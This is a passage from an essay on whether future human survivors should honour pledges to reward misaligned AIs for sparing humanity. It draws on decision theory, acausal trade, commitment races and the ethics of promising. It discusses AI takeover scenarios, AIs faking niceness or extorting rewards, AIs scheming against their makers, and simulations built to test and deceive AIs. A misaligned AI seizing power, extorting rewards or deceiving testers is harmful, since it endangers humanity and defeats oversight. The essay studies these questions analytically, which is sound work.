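He makes the case at length in *Against dynamic consistency*, which draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*. On this view, you now and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers who share most of their values. Today's self may bind tomorrow's if it has the means. But merely intending tomorrow's self to do something doesn't oblige it to, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

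DiGiovanni grants that people often follow through on ordinary intentions. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and conscience may lead someone to keep a friend's secret after promising to. But he suspects that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve in acausal trade, because they could still decide otherwise when the time came.

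The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, had asked why the hitchhiker should need to bind himself. If he would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm unless he paid, he could skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with another story. Your mother, who values your life as much as you do, finds you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker likewise has no reason to pay once he has arrived safely. This treats the hitchhiker before and after the ride as two people, which is a little odd. The argument fits the pledge better, because the people who make it really are different from the people who owe the payment.

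Wei Dai was puzzled by DiGiovanni's position that someone who cares only about the one real world might want to overrule their later self, who knows more about that world. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives, as the hitchhiker does in the desert and in the city. That answer seems sufficient. The earlier self can accept everything the later self knows and still want to bind it, because somebody else is reacting to how the later self will behave. But this explains only why people today would want to bind the survivors. It doesn't give survivors who are not bound a reason to reward the AIs.

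DiGiovanni's objection is weaker if the other branches physically exist, because they are then part of the real world. He accepts that a choice can matter because of what it implies about other agents' choices, so he could still accept the evidential argument for rewarding the AIs.

He also seems to be in the majority. Schwarz remarks in the blog post *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers do not seem to believe in norms that directly connect past beliefs to present ones. Schwarz thinks they are wrong, and *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) argues that such norms are compelling enough to overturn the old rule that belief should be proportioned to the evidence. But these norms are about belief, so survivors could accept all of them and still see no duty to carry out their ancestors' plan.

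People may honour old plans even if rationality doesn't require it. Doody suggests in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* that people care about the stories others could tell about their conduct over time, and that social life has made this desire inescapable for us. Survivors might give up ten planets so they could say their civilization kept its word. But they would need to still care about such stories and to see the pledge as part of their own story.

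### Which past to be faithful to

Even if the survivors accept updatelessness, they still have to decide which earlier beliefs to use, and this matters much more for the pledge than for the hitchhiker. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases where the agent gains at the moment of choosing from cases like the counterfactual mugging, where the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In the second kind, whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the *prior*, the beliefs the agent starts from. Demski adds that a decision theory can be updateless in the first kind of case but not the second.

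Demski defends updatelessness in *Coherent Care*, arguing that we should judge a way of deciding by how well agents who use it do on average, and that by this standard it is better to pay the mugger. But he concedes a real drawback, which is that an updateless agent needs a prior as well as its present beliefs, while causal and evidential theorists can work from present beliefs alone. He says that one of the main philosophical questions for the theory is what that prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

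Wei Dai had set out a longer list of difficulties in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). Several of them affect the survivors directly:

- Updateless theory assumes that agents have no *indexical* values, such as wanting things to go well for me in particular. Humans seem to have them, and survivors may care more about their own civilization than about its counterparts in other branches.
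- If a few causal agents mix unnoticed with many updateless ones and meet in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, the causal agents do better. A civilization that refused to pay while most others paid would likewise keep its planets at the others' expense.
- The theory treats an agent as able to read its own source code and work out mathematically how its choices relate to other agents' choices. Humans can't do this, and nobody has explained how they should estimate such correlations instead.

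Wei Dai, who had by then mostly stopped working on decision theory, wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list and most were wide open. Anyone who expects the survivors to reward the AI because of updatelessness is therefore predicting that they will settle these problems in the AI's favour.

### Learning that alignment was easy

Suppose the survivors eventually work out that alignment was easy everywhere, so that 99.9% of civilizations like theirs succeed. In the earlier example, the policy of pledging and paying was worth +45 planets when the chance of success was 0.5. At 0.999 it is worth

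(0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000) − (0.999 × 10) = 0.1 − 9.99 ≈ −9.9 planets.

With the other numbers unchanged, the policy stops being worthwhile once the chance of success passes ten in eleven, or about 91%.

When the survivors learn that they won, they learn which branch they are in, which an updateless agent ignores by design. Learning how hard alignment is differs because that may be closer to a fact of mathematics or computer science. If it is such a fact and alignment is easy, then it is easy in every branch. Decision theorists discuss the same problem using a version of counterfactual mugging in which a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. An agent that ignores what it has learned even about facts like these is *logically updateless*.

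The choice matters because the +45 may be an average of two very different cases. People might have put the chance of success at 50% because they thought alignment was equally likely to be easy, with 99.9% of branches succeeding, or hard, with only 0.1% succeeding. The policy is then worth about −9.9 planets if alignment is easy and +99.9 if it is hard, which averages to +45. Survivors who know alignment was easy and still follow the policy do so almost entirely for the sake of a hard world that was never possible.

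A misaligned AI might see this too. If it takes over and works out that alignment is hard, it knows that the rich survivors of an easy world cannot exist. Suppose it therefore puts its chance of being in a survivor's simulation at only 0.1%. By Matolcsi's inequality, ten planets would then be far too few, and it would want about a thousand. The few survivors in a hard world should be willing to offer that much, because they win so rarely that they would give up an average of only one planet per branch. The policy would still be worth +98.9.

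One commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed a compromise in which agents would take account of everything they calculate but not of what they observe, so they would never be penalised for thinking clearly. Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between learning by reasoning and learning by observation. Soto added that even if all advanced agents drew the line in the same place, some might see an advantage in not respecting it.

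The survivors would run into the first difficulty immediately, because their victory is evidence about how hard alignment was. If they start with equal odds that alignment was easy or hard and then take account of having won, they should be 99.9% sure it was easy. Under the compromise they would have to disregard this evidence and do the calculation from scratch, which a civilization with a million years to spare probably could. If Soares is right that such outcomes are nearly fixed in advance, survivors would usually find that they had been almost bound to win, and the case for rewarding the AIs would fail. If they found that everything had depended on an election or a chance meeting, the earlier policy might still look good.

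In a comment on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that updateless agents have to avoid information. To him, learning means responding to news in the way one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the past self has to decide in advance which news should change the plan. If it lets too little news change the plan, the agent will stick to foolish policies, and if it lets too much, others can exploit the agent. No general rule determines how much to allow, so agents with different priors will allow different amounts.

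Demski has proposed that updateless agents should eventually take into account what they have learned. Under a principle he describes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an agent acts on the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward without limit. If the date lagged a day behind the present, a hitchhiker would still pay on the evening of his rescue. But a civilization that waited long enough would be acting on beliefs formed after it knew it had won, and by those beliefs keeping its promise only means giving up ten planets. Unless the date moves forward extremely slowly, the survivors could avoid keeping the promise by delaying.

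*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) deals with possibilities that an agent hadn't thought of when it made its plan. When the agent discovers one, it asks what prior it should have had, and then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. For example, the survivors might discover that most misaligned AIs have their own reason to spare people, one that nobody in the 2020s had imagined. They would then conclude that the pledge had hardly changed any AI's behaviour and was never worth making, so they could withhold the reward and still be updateless in this sense.

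### Extortion and the race to commit first

Shlegeris wanted only a weak promise because acausal trade seemed "potentially really scary". Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains one thing that could go wrong when agents choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out her steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

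Kokotajlo writes that adopting updatelessness is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have a motive to do it before they have thought enough. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

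A civilization known to honour whatever its ancestors would have agreed to could attract demands from distant agents. Matolcsi's offer is meant for an AI that has its own use for the planet. Another AI might have no use for the Earth and threaten to kill everyone only because it expects a reward for sparing them. The two could behave identically in a test. To tell them apart, the survivors would have to know what each would have done if nobody ever gave such rewards. A promise to reward every AI that shows mercy would oblige them to reward both.

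An agent that keeps an open mind can also be exploited. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. If she will never swerve, he foresees this and swerves himself. But Alice hasn't considered that some drivers are crazy and never swerve, whatever she does. If learning about them would make her reconsider, an ordinary driver can refuse to swerve, which makes her think of crazy drivers and give way. If she would never reconsider, she will crash into the first crazy driver she meets. The post favors reconsidering, despite the risk of being exploited.

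Superintelligent agents may find a way out of these races, but so far the argument for that is weak. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist a distant bully by making its own commitment before simulating the bully. Within four days the author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. Soto doubts that intelligence alone will help, because every player gets better at cheating as well as at cooperating. He compares the problem to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, still treated the problem as unsettled, because the power to make credible commitments could help AIs cooperate or lock them into incompatible demands.

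### What a weaker pledge gives the AI

Matolcsi agreed that the danger of blackmail ruled out an unconditional commitment. He suggested committing instead to go through with the scheme if it turned out to have no serious additional downsides, and if its benefits and drawbacks were roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

Matolcsi's pledge is stricter than Shlegeris's. Under Shlegeris's, the survivors can refuse for any reason they still endorse after careful thought, including that they now care more about filling planets with happy people. Under Matolcsi's, they can refuse if they discover that rewarding the AIs encourages extortion, but not merely because they are no longer afraid.

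His wording leaves a large loophole, though, because it doesn't specify whose values to use in measuring the benefits. Survivors who thought sparing Earth was worth only one planet could claim that the benefits had turned out much smaller than people thought in 2024. To close the loophole, the pledge would have to record how much its makers valued being spared and require the survivors to use that figure.

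The pledge would also need a test for what counts as a good excuse. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which is mainly about deals between governments or individuals, distinguishes regretting a bet because you lost it from regretting it because you come to see that your reasoning was bad even given what you could have known. Only the second kind of regret would justify cancelling, and the parties could agree in advance on a future AI model to judge. By this test, survivors could not refuse just because they had won and the reward was due. A discovery that alignment had been easy all along is harder to classify, because someone could in principle have worked it out in 2024, but in practice nobody could. The pledge would have to say explicitly whether such a discovery is a good excuse.

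Forethought also shows that waiting rules out some bargains, because they are possible only while both sides are uncertain. Nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Shlegeris would have humanity make its real decision after the uncertainty is gone, when those bargains are no longer possible.

An AI deciding now whether to spare humans has to estimate the probability that it will be rewarded. As before, that probability must exceed 10% if the AI thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and 40% if it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is simulated. Suppose it expects a 60% chance that the survivors will find nothing wrong with the scheme. If half of the civilizations that find nothing wrong would keep a conditional pledge, the chance of a reward is 30%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. If humanity has promised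 only to consider a reward, and one in ten of those civilizations would choose to give one on the merits, the chance is 6%, and the AI should refuse in both cases.

The whole difference between 30% and 6% comes from survivors who would rather not reward the AI but would keep their word. Wei Dai's comparison with the child suggests that there may be very few of them, in which case Matolcsi's pledge is worth no more to the AI than Shlegeris's. Making the pledge unconditional might not add to its value, because an AI that knew about commitment races would have reason to doubt that any sensible civilization would keep it unconditionally.

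Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. That is plausible for an AI that can predict the survivors well, because it would learn little from a promise. But a newly powerful AI that could not yet model a civilization a million years older than itself might have to rely much more on what humans had published.

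## Moral reasons to pay and not to pay

Most people who keep a promise do so because they think breaking it would wrong somebody. Survivors who thought the same way might reward AIs that spared humans even if decision theory gave them no reason to. But this pledge is an unusual promise, because the people who made it may be long dead when the reward is due, and the AIs that earn it may never have been able to respond to it.

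### Whether the pledge is a promise at all

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. According to Scanlon's *Promising* (1998), many think promising is a social practice whose rules people have a duty to follow, while others think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person it disappoints.

David Hume thought it mysterious that people could create a duty merely by willing it, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he explained promising as a human invention. People notice that everybody gains when they can rely on one another's word, so they keep their own, and a moral feeling in favour of doing so develops alongside the self-interest. Liberman (2020) writes that it is in our interest to keep promises because breaking them is bad for us and for our reputation as trustworthy people.

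An early misaligned AI could take part in a practice of making and keeping promises. If humans cheat the first AI that helps them, the next one may hear of it and refuse to help. A simulated AI can't warn anyone unless the survivors let it, though other AIs in their civilization might notice how they treated it. An AI in another branch shares no society with the survivors, so it can't damage their reputation. That leaves only the survivors' feeling that they ought to keep their promise. People brought up to keep promises often feel bad about breaking one even if nobody will ever find out. Hume bases moral obligation on feelings of this kind, so on his account survivors who had them would be obliged in much the same way as anyone else. They might well still have these feelings after a million years if they continued to make promises to each other.

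John Rawls treated promise-keeping as a matter of fairness. On his account, someone who voluntarily takes advantage of a just practice of promising and then breaks its rules is a free-rider. This applies to anyone who makes the pledge, lives to see alignment succeed and keeps the promised planets, but it doesn't obviously apply to survivors who never promised anything.

Thomas Scanlon objected that such accounts pick the wrong victim, because a broken promise mainly harms the person who received it, not everybody who relies on promising. He proposed *Principle F* instead. Suppose A leads B to expect that A will do something. Unless B agrees to let A off, or A has some special justification, A must do it if:

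- A created the expectation voluntarily and on purpose;
- A knows that B wants to be assured of it;
- A was trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think he succeeded;
- B knows that A has these intentions and beliefs, A intends B to know this and knows that B does, and B knows that too.

An early misaligned AI could meet all these conditions in one conversation with the people making the offer. A simulated AI comes close to meeting them. The survivors can read its thoughts, so they know that it wants assurance and whether it feels assured. But it only thinks it *likely* that anyone is running a simulation, so it can hardly know what they intend. Principle F may therefore not strictly apply, but Scanlon derives it from a more basic duty not to manipulate others unfairly. The survivors would seem to clearly breach that duty if they copied a promise into the AI's world, watched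 the AI rewrite its own mind because of it, and then kept the planets.

An AI in another branch has a much weaker claim. People who published the pledge before the branches split were trying to reassure it, but neither they nor their descendants can know whether it read the pledge, believed it or wanted reassurance. If nobody published a pledge and the AI merely worked out that a grateful civilization might pay, Scanlon's principle gives it no claim, because nobody led it to expect a reward. Under Meacham's decision theory, by contrast, survivors should pay whether or not anyone promised to.

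Scanlon's account also faces an old charge of circularity, which is particularly damaging here. B usually trusts A to keep his word because A is obliged to keep it. But if the obligation comes from B's trust, it doesn't exist until B already trusts him. In everyday life, B can instead base her trust on A's record or on the general habit of keeping promises. An AI has no record of how civilizations treat AIs in other branches and can never get one. If it trusts humans anyway, it may create the duty it was hoping for, but it couldn't have relied on that duty when deciding whether to trust them.

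Joseph Raz's account avoids the circle because it doesn't depend on trust. He thought people have a *normative power* to bind themselves by promising, and that they have it because it is valuable to them, giving them more control over their lives and helping them cooperate. On his view, a promise gives a person a reason to do what they promised and a reason to disregard most considerations against it. Matolcsi needs this kind of protection from his future self. On Raz's account, someone who has promised ten planets is not supposed to keep weighing their other uses.

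The power to promise that Raz describes could perhaps bind Matolcsi even to an AI in another branch, but it is a power to bind oneself. If it is valuable because it gives people control over their own lives, it is hard to see why it should extend to planets belonging to people born a million years later, since it would take control away from them. Ronquist notes in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* that Raz ended up defending a narrower power to promise than his earlier writings suggest.

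### Promises nobody accepted

Many philosophers think a promise also needs some response from the person who receives it. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift. If the recipient refuses a gift, the giver has only tried to give it. An early misaligned AI can accept the promise by saying yes. A simulated AI can accept when the simulators reveal themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hallie Liberto that allows for such late acceptance. She discusses promises to people who are absent or not yet identified, and concludes that it must be possible to accept a promise after the obligation has begun.

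Another suggestion, from the philosopher Albrecht, is that people can accept a promise on behalf of someone they are already responsible for, as parents do when they promise a small child a good education. The simulators might do the same for their AI, since they made it. This doesn't work for an AI in another branch, which the survivors neither made nor look after. That AI could show its acceptance by sparing people, but the survivors would never find out.

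Perhaps the pledge is closer to an oath. Kyle Fruh argues that people who swear oaths bind themselves without owing anything to a particular counterparty, so nobody has to accept the oath. But then nobody has standing to complain if it is broken. Thomas Hobbes thought a man could not be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can also release. A civilization that owed the reward only to itself could vote to release itself.

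People would make the pledge because they were afraid of being killed, and many think that a promise to a robber doesn't bind. But a robber frightens his victim to get the promise, whereas no AI had demanded anything when Nelson and Matolcsi made their offers, and the AIs that might earn the reward had not yet been built.

### Keeping other people's promises

Matolcsi is willing to put a lot of his own resources toward the payment if he lives to see alignment succeed. People born later would not have made the pledge themselves.

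The philosopher Janna Thompson defended inherited obligations in *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002), a book about treaties and historical wrongs. A nation that signs a treaty expects its citizens to keep it a century later. Those citizens will sign treaties of their own and expect the same of their successors, so they can't consistently disregard the treaties they inherited. By the same reasoning, the survivors should honour the pledge if they make commitments that they want later generations to keep. A civilization that expects to last for billions of years will probably make some. It might not need to if its members live forever, but then some of them may have made the pledge themselves.

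This argument can't justify every burden that ancestors might impose. If they had promised an AI half the universe, they would have promised something that wasn't theirs to give. Ten planets is a much more reasonable demand, and it would take a smaller share of what the survivors own than almost any tax does.

Inheritance law suggests a simpler argument. When a man dies in debt, his creditors are paid out of his estate before his heirs get anything, even if he lost the borrowed money at cards. Survivors who have inherited a universe therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing out that the pledge did them no good. But this argument works only if there was a debt in the first place. It is strong for an early misaligned AI that kept its side of a deal, and weak for an AI in another branch that never agreed to anything. (Whether people actually keep promises they have inherited is a matter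 for experiments.)

Philosophers have written more about promises made *to* the dead. In the mid-twentieth century, critics of utilitarianism imagined a castaway on a desert island who makes a promise to another castaway, who then dies. Nobody will be disappointed if the survivor breaks the promise, but he still seems obliged to keep it. This is hard to explain if promises bind only because of the expectations they create.

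The AI in another branch resembles the dead man, since it will never learn what the survivors did. If its branch physically exists, its claim may be stronger than his, because it still wants its paperclips. If its branch is only a possibility, its claim is weaker, because the dead man actually lived, heard the promise and perhaps died more easily for it.

### Mercy for pay

Even if the pledge is not a binding promise, the survivors might owe a merciful AI thanks, since people usually feel grateful when someone helps them out of goodwill. But only the early misaligned AI has helped the survivors themselves. The AI in another branch helped other people, and the simulated AI may have helped only actors.

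An AI that spared humans may have wanted only the reward. That alone doesn't rule out gratitude, since patients often thank a surgeon who bills them. But the AI also created the danger it spared people from, and in that respect it resembles a kidnapper who treats his hostages well and frees them for a ransom, which does them no favour.

Matolcsi doesn't expect the takeover to be peaceful, even if the AI accepts his terms. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he points out that losing part of the reward would matter far less to an AI than a better chance of being the first to take over. He guesses that it would leave Papua New Guinea alone, but might use nuclear weapons on the United States if that helped it win. On his scale, an AI that killed half of humanity while taking power and then left everyone else in peace would still earn about five planets. Hardly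 anyone would say it deserved them, but the reward is meant to save the people who are left.

If the reward went only to AIs that seized power, an AI would do better to seize power than to behave well. To prevent this, Matolcsi would also reward a simulated AI that is capable of scheming against its makers but decides not to, and lets them train it until its values match theirs. The simulators would save a copy from before its values changed, revive it, and reward it at least as much as they would an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor. The AI that let itself be trained comes much closer to deserving a reward than one that seized power, because it hurt nobody, though it may have behaved well only for the reward.

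A merciful AI has a stronger claim based on fairness than on gratitude, because it gave something up at humans' request and on terms humans chose. The AI in another branch gave up a real planet. The simulated AI gave up only a simulated one, but it also permanently altered its own mind. Whether fairness requires these survivors to pay depends on whether humans in different branches count as one party. If they do, humanity has received what it bargained for and hasn't paid. If they don't, the humans who were spared are in one branch, while those with planets to give are in another and have taken nothing from anyone.

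### Christiano's argument

In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered a reason for favouring some AIs that is unrelated to promises or gratitude. He explained it later that year in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*.

If we simulated the Earth from early in its history and let evolution run again, it could produce another intelligent species with different values, which might seem much worse to us. But before evolution ran on the real Earth, those values were as likely to appear there as ours were. Someone choosing from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which species she would belong to, would have no reason to prefer that humans control the future.

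Giving the world to a random species would still be a bad policy, because any species that did so would lose its own world and get nothing back. Christiano would therefore run many simulations and pick a species that would do the same in humanity's position. The species that follow this policy end up with one another's worlds, and together they control as much as before. They benefit because the new owners already run on computers, so they can keep up with AI without the risk of building one whose goals nobody shares. Even someone who cares only about her own values might take part, since she might be in such a simulation herself and this policy would let her out.

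Christiano doesn't expect anyone to do this. He said he was about 40% confident in his views on the subject, and described the scheme as a thought experiment to show that at least one kind of unaligned AI could be as good as an aligned one. He would still rather build an aligned AI, because handing over the world is hard to reverse. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay about his argument written partly with GPT-4, notes that he is not very specific about how to tell whether a civilization is "nice", and that a civilization could fake niceness to exploit whoever was testing it.

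Sparing humans does not show that an AI is what Christiano is looking for. The AI had humans in its power and left them alone, but it did so while thinking that somebody might be watching and might reward it. The survivors have already won and have nothing to gain by paying. To find out how the AI would behave in their position, they would have to simulate it as the winner and see whether it paid what it owed to humans who had no hold over it. Matolcsi's test does not do this, so an AI that cared only about paperclips and followed causal decision theory could pass it by sparing people for a reward, yet fail Christiano's by keeping everything once it had won.

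The argument also depends on the AI's values coming from roughly the same random process as human values. But a company training an AI on human writing is a different process from evolution, and Christiano leaves open how much weight to give a loose analogy between the two.

His other, more practical worry is that companies can train AIs to be charming and persuasive whatever they really want, and that such AIs may plead very movingly for control of their own resources. He believes that AIs will probably deserve moral concern but that giving them more power over the world could still be a terrible mistake, and he expects public debate to confuse the two questions. Survivors facing an eloquent AI would also struggle to separate them, which is a good reason to fix the terms of the reward beforehand. But ten planets are far less than the whole future, so survivors could pay the AI that much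 without thinking its values were as good as their own.

### What else the planets could be used for

Matolcsi admits that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, because to save one planet elsewhere, the survivors would give up several that they could have filled with happy people. He compares his moral views to a parliament. The utilitarian members oppose the deal, but he gives a lot of weight to the members who simply don't want his friends and their children to be killed.

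Could the utilitarian take comfort in what the AI does with its planets? *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect unaligned AIs to create hardly anything of value are often picturing a stereotype, the paperclip maximizer. Suppose instead that each planet is worth *v* times as much in the AI's hands as in human hands. Giving the AI ten planets then loses only 10 × (1 − *v*). But the planet it spares would also have been worth *v* in its hands, so saving that planet gains only 1 − *v*. In the earlier example, humans had an even chance of winning and the pledge had a one-in-ten chance of changing the AI's mind. If a living Earth is worth one planet, the policy is now worth

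(1 − *v*) × (0.05 − 5) = −4.95 × (1 − *v*) planets.

If *v* is ½, the expected loss falls from 4.95 planets to about 2.5. If *v* is −1, because the AI would do as much harm with a planet as humans would do good, the loss rises to 9.9. The deal is worthwhile for her only if she thinks the AI would use planets better than humans would, in which case she should probably give it many more than ten.

Soares's view that one large universe is worth more than two small ones makes the trade look even worse. He argued that two people can have more fun in one room than in two separate rooms. As an extreme case, suppose the value of a universe grows with the square of the number of planets in it. A civilization with a million planets that gives away ten then loses about 20 million units of value to save a lone Earth elsewhere, which is worth one unit. If value grew in proportion to the number of planets,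 the civilization would lose only ten units to save one.

The example of the room probably doesn't apply to planets, though. People in a room can talk to each other, but people in different galaxies would wait millions of years for a reply. Once a civilization is too big for its members to meet, adding planets probably adds more good lives without making the existing ones much better.

Wei Dai's objection, that a small share of resources is a large loss to anyone who values resources linearly, is harder to answer. It matters most for the bigger payment that might be needed if sparing the Earth slowed an AI's expansion. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses three galaxies out of about 15 billion, so the one part in ten million that Matolcsi thought people could give up would be 1,500 galaxies. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano predicted that people who mainly want a good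 life for themselves and their families will be easy to satisfy after AI. He expected any remaining fights over resources to be between greedy people, states competing for prominence and people with impartial values, including utilitarians. Easily satisfied survivors would hardly notice the loss of 1,500 galaxies, but a utilitarian would see room in them for an enormous number of happy lives.

Still, this objection only matters to people who think creating happy people is as important as saving those who already exist, and many people don't. If nobody settles the ten planets, the people who would have lived there will never exist to regret it. But the people on the other branch's Earth, if that branch physically exists, are already alive and want to keep living.

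Matolcsi was irritated by people who warn parents that AI will probably kill their children but would not commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to making that less likely. He thought they should admit that they care mainly about humanity's cosmic potential. This is a little unfair, since someone can care very much about the children and doubt that any AI would believe the promise. But his complaint applies to someone who thinks the trade would work and still wants to keep the resources.

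The utilitarians don't need to agree to the reward if a few other people are willing to pay it from their own share. Forethought has discussed a similar compromise on a much larger scale. Present-day values would govern the region of space around us, and distant regions would go to whatever produces the most value.

### Goals nobody should pay for

Paperclips are a convenient example because they are harmless, but an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about people or animals, some of which could be horrible. Matolcsi wouldn't mind much if an AI used its planets to keep rats on heroin, but if it planned to commit a moral atrocity on ten planets, he would refuse to pay and try to negotiate instead. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might accept thirty planets of robot foxes that felt nothing in place of ten planets of real ones.

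Some goals are very hard to negotiate over. An AI might want to control the particular people in its own world, and the survivors couldn't allow that if those people were conscious. If the people were actors, the AI might lose interest once it found out. It might also foresee this and decide it had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Any limit on what the survivors will give therefore makes the pledge less useful against the AIs with the most disturbing goals.

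Few people think that a promise to do something monstrous is binding, so the survivors would be entitled to set some limits on how the AI uses its reward. But they shouldn't add new ones when the reward is due. A strict total utilitarian might conclude that ten planets of paperclips are an atrocity because they take the place of a hundred billion happy lives. A limit that excluded such uses would cancel the pledge altogether. Matolcsi's original condition, that the AI must not torture sentient beings, is narrow enough to state in advance, and an AI can tell whether it applies.

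Total utilitarians might even support paying some AIs with repugnant goals. If an AI would otherwise fill its whole universe with something terrible, persuading it not to could be worth much more to them than saving one planet. Matolcsi suggests giving quite a lot to a simulated AI that changes itself so it will never do the things people find most objectionable. Such a reward might also bring back the extortion problem by attracting AIs that only pretend to have terrible plans.

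### Whether the survivors may run the simulations

The reward may also require the survivors to do something wrong before they hand over any planets, because the simulations could harm the people in them. To limit the harm, Matolcsi would replace the simulated people with consenting actors or with *philosophical zombies*, beings that behave like people but feel nothing. Such zombies may not be possible. Some philosophers think that anything running the same computation as a human brain would have the same experiences, in which case a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person is a person.

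If the simulated people have to be conscious, the survivors would need to create a great many of them. For an AI to think it equally likely to be simulated or real, there must be roughly one simulated takeover for every real one. If the pledge changes the mind of one AI in ten, the survivors must put ten populations through a simulated takeover for each real population they save. With eight billion people on each Earth, that is eighty billion simulated people for every eight billion saved. If the AI instead saw one chance in eleven of being simulated, the lowest odds that could make ten planets a fair reward for sparing humans, the survivors would simulate as many people as they saved.

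Most of those eighty billion need not die, because the simulators would stop an AI once they saw it harming people. They would still live through a conquest, and perhaps a war, that the simulators had arranged. Matolcsi would offer them an afterlife as compensation, but he concedes that not everyone thinks every harm can be compensated. Parents also create people without their consent, but the simulators, unlike most parents, would be planning a catastrophe for the people they create. If the survivors had to use real planets and wait for life to evolve there, they would also be responsible for hundreds of millions of years of animal pain.

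The survivors can't replace the simulated AI itself with an actor or a zombie. If they refused on principle to create sentient AIs in simulations, a real AI that was sentient would know that it wasn't in one. It could then kill everyone without fear of losing a reward. Matolcsi recognizes a similar gap in his rule that everyone the simulators create must end up glad to exist. An AI too miserable for that would know that decent simulators wouldn't have created it. He accepts this risk because he thinks the rule matters more than protecting people from such an unlikely AI. Any moral rule the survivors follow creates this problem if a young AI can predict the rule and check whether its world breaks it. Replacing simulated people with zombies may avoid the problem, because the AI can't tell whether the people around it are conscious.

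In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if developers create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous AIs and mistreating AIs. The survivors would be safe from the AIs in their simulations, but they would be deliberately creating misaligned minds, deceiving them about their world and testing them. Matolcsi even considers tampering with a simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimates how often humans solve alignment. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust its own calculation. He has mixed feelings about whether such tampering is permissible.

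He also proposes different odds for an AI that mainly wants to survive. If it handed power to an aligned successor, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only left people alone, they would toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off. If it harmed people needlessly, it would have at most a 25% chance of surviving. Matolcsi says he isn't threatening anyone, because he wants every AI to be better off for having existed. But an AI that spared everyone and was switched off after losing the coin toss might reasonably disagree.

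The survivors could avoid most of these problems if they could reward AIs in other branches without simulating them, as Habryka preferred. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi replied that the survivors would still have to find out what such AIs want and which ones spare humans. He thought there was about a 50% chance that this would require simulations of some kind. They might need far fewer simulations for this than for convincing every young AI that somebody could be watching.

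## Estimates of how likely payment is and how few payers it needs

A few writers have guessed how many survivors would pay AIs from their own share and how much they would give. None of their numbers comes from a survey or an experiment.

### A millionth without a promise

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI risk, made two such guesses in August 2025. He had in mind early misaligned AIs that help humans prevent a takeover. Some of these AIs might be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe's resources or less. Finnveden expects that in most futures where humans stay in charge, many different people will have some power. He thinks at least one person in 1,000 would sympathise with such an AI and want to give it at least 1/1,000 of what they own. If everybody owns an equal share, that comes to

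1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of everything. With eight billion people, there would be eight million donors, and none of them need have promised anything.

Some AIs would value a millionth of the universe nearly as much as a tenth of it. Finnveden considers an AI that cares equally about each tenfold increase in its resources, in a universe that could support 10⁵⁴ human lives. If a billion AIs split a millionth of the universe, each gets enough for 10³⁹ lives, compared with 10⁴⁴ if they split a tenth. Starting from enough for a single life, the smaller payment is worth 39 tenfold increases, and the larger one adds only five more.

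He thinks a payment of this size is likely even without a promise, so he doesn't expect a promise to add very much. A strong promise might raise the AI's chance of getting its millionth by about ten percentage points, partly by removing practical obstacles. For example, a company might fail to save the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or never reveal what the AI had done, so sympathisers would not know whom to pay, or how.

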